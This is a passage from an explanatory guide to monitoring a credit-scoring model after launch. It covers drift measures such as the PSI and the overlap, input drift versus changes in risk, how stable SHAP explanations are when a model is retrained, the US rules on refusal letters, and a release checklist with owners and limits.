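A change can also be real but too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100,000 customers in which the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The change is statistically significant under a standard test, but few lenders would care about it. The paper suggests using the overlap, a measure that is easier to explain. It takes the smaller of the old and new shares for each group and adds them up. The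 lender's overlap is 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85, so 85% of the distribution is unchanged. The overlap still works when a group is empty, whereas the PSI becomes infinite.

There is no formula for how small an overlap the lender should accept. Such limits are hard to set in advance because, as *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) explains, the stable data used for comparison contain, by definition, no examples of drift. The lender can create some by altering old records, for instance by entering 5% of yearly incomes as monthly ones, and then check whether its alarm goes off.

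### Different applicants or different risks

The PSI covers only the inputs. Suppose that 7% of borrowers with lower debts default and 24% of those with high debts, and that, to keep the arithmetic simple, the lender approves everyone. Defaults could then rise from 10% to 13% in two quite different ways:

| | Share with high debts | Default rate, lower debts | Default rate, high debts | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | PSI |
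|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 7% | 24% | 10% | 10% | – |
| More people have high debts | 35% | 7% | 24% | 13% | 13% | 0.115 |
| High debts become riskier | 20% | 7% | 37% | 10% | 13% | 0 |

In the second row, the model is still right about everyone. The lender should find out why applicants have changed, check that its training data included enough people like the new ones, and prepare for more refusals. It may not need to retrain the model. In the third row, the model is wrong and the PSI doesn't detect the problem. The lender has to recalibrate the model or retrain it on recent loans, and until then officers themselves should review applicants with high debts.

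A third possibility is that only the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a bad sign. If a new company checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every applicant looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Retraining would hide the fault, so the lender should correct the input.

The lender has to wait 24 months for each loan's label, so changes in risk are slow to appear. It can get an earlier warning by comparing the share of new borrowers who are 30 days late after six months with the share among older loans at the same age. A higher share is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't replace the label, because being late early on isn't the same as defaulting.

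### When retraining changes the reasons

A retrained model can be as accurate as the old one but produce different explanations for its predictions. Debts and missed payments are correlated, so training on a new sample of loans may change how the model divides their shared effect. Our applicant's contributions might change from +0.9 for debts and +0.7 for the missed payment to +0.6 and +1.0. Her predicted risk would still be 23%, but the missed payment would now be the main reason.

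Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured how consistently SHAP identifies the same inputs as important. They trained six models to predict whether shipments of medical supplies went by air or by land and sea. They retrained each model 20 times on different random splits of the data and used SHAP to find its five most important inputs each time. They scored the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of inputs on both by the number on at least one, so two lists that share four of their five inputs score 4/6, or 0.67. Between retrained versions of the same model, the average score was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for a random forest, but 0.38 for a baseline neural network. Between different kinds of model, it was 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points.

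The results in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) look more reassuring, with average correlations of 0.990 between the importance rankings of retrained random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. But a correlation over a whole ranking can hide disagreement about the most important inputs. In the freight study, such correlations between different models were 0.83 or more, largely because most of the 47 inputs hardly mattered in any model.

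The way people measure stability also affects the result. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds gave an unstable order for 23% of pairs of inputs. The figure was 37% when the test cases varied too, so the lender should compare versions on the same applicants. The explanation method can also add instability. In one test on credit data in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs of SHAP disagreed about the leading input in 42.9% of comparisons. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim of stability must name the method. The lender avoids this source of instability because it reads the contributions directly from its additive model.

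Even so, a reason can change while the model stays the same. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a case in which the leading reason changed only because the comparison group did. If heavy debts became common enough to raise the average contribution of debts by 0.3, the contribution of our applicant's debts relative to that average would fall to +0.6, and her missed payment would become the leading reason. The lender must therefore store the comparison group along with the model version.

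To measure the change before a release, the lender can run both versions on the same 500 past applicants and count how many get:

- a different decision
- a different main reason
- advice that no longer works.

*ReasonX* (2026) showed the last of these problems with small trees trained on two halves of the same income data. For the same person, some changes that would have altered the first tree's prediction were not fully valid for the second.

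Some variation is normal. If retraining on random samples of the old data changes the main reason for the decision for 5% of applicants, and the new version changes it for 18%, the lender should find out why. It shouldn't reject the new version just because its explanations differ, since the world may have changed and stable explanations can still be wrong.

In the United States, the reasons in a refusal letter must come from the model that made the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, under which the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored". That rule does not cover announcements of new versions. But the lender has promised refused applicants the same rules for 12 months, so it must either keep the old version for them or accept anyone whom either version would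 approve. If it gave advice without such a promise and the advice no longer works, it should tell the people who received it. Officers need to be told of any change to a rule they rely on before the new version makes its first live decision, and the auditor should be told about every release.

### The release checklist

The limits below are invented. If any test fails, the current version stays in use until the owner and the auditor agree in writing on a remedy. If the current version has the same fault, officers decide without the model.

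| Owner | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Contributions add up to the score on 1,000 records | No difference above 0.001 |
| Developers | More missed payments never lower the risk | No exception in any curve or pair table |
| Developers | Training code recalculates 1,000 live inputs | All identical |
| Developers | 20 applications with missing or impossible inputs | No predictions; all go to an officer |
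| Head of lending | Net benefit on loans not used in training or earlier tests | At least 0.03, and no more than 0.003 below the current version |
| Risk manager | Calibration on the same loans | Total defaults within 15% of the number predicted |
| Risk manager | Drift in each input, every month | Investigate if chance is an unlikely explanation and the overlap is below 0.90 |
| Senior officer | 60 reference cases | All decisions as expected; a written explanation for any change in the reasons |
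| Senior officer | Officers' study, if the screen or the main reasons have changed | Same pass mark as before launch |
| Auditor | Recall and false-alarm rate for each large subgroup | Neither worse by more than 3 percentage points |
| Auditor | 100 trial letters, recalculated with the stored version | All match |
| Auditor | Main reasons for 500 past applicants, old version against new | Investigate if more than 10% change |
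| Compliance team | Refusal letters from the past 12 months | The lender can keep every promise |
| IT manager | Practice switch back to the previous version | Complete within 30 minutes |
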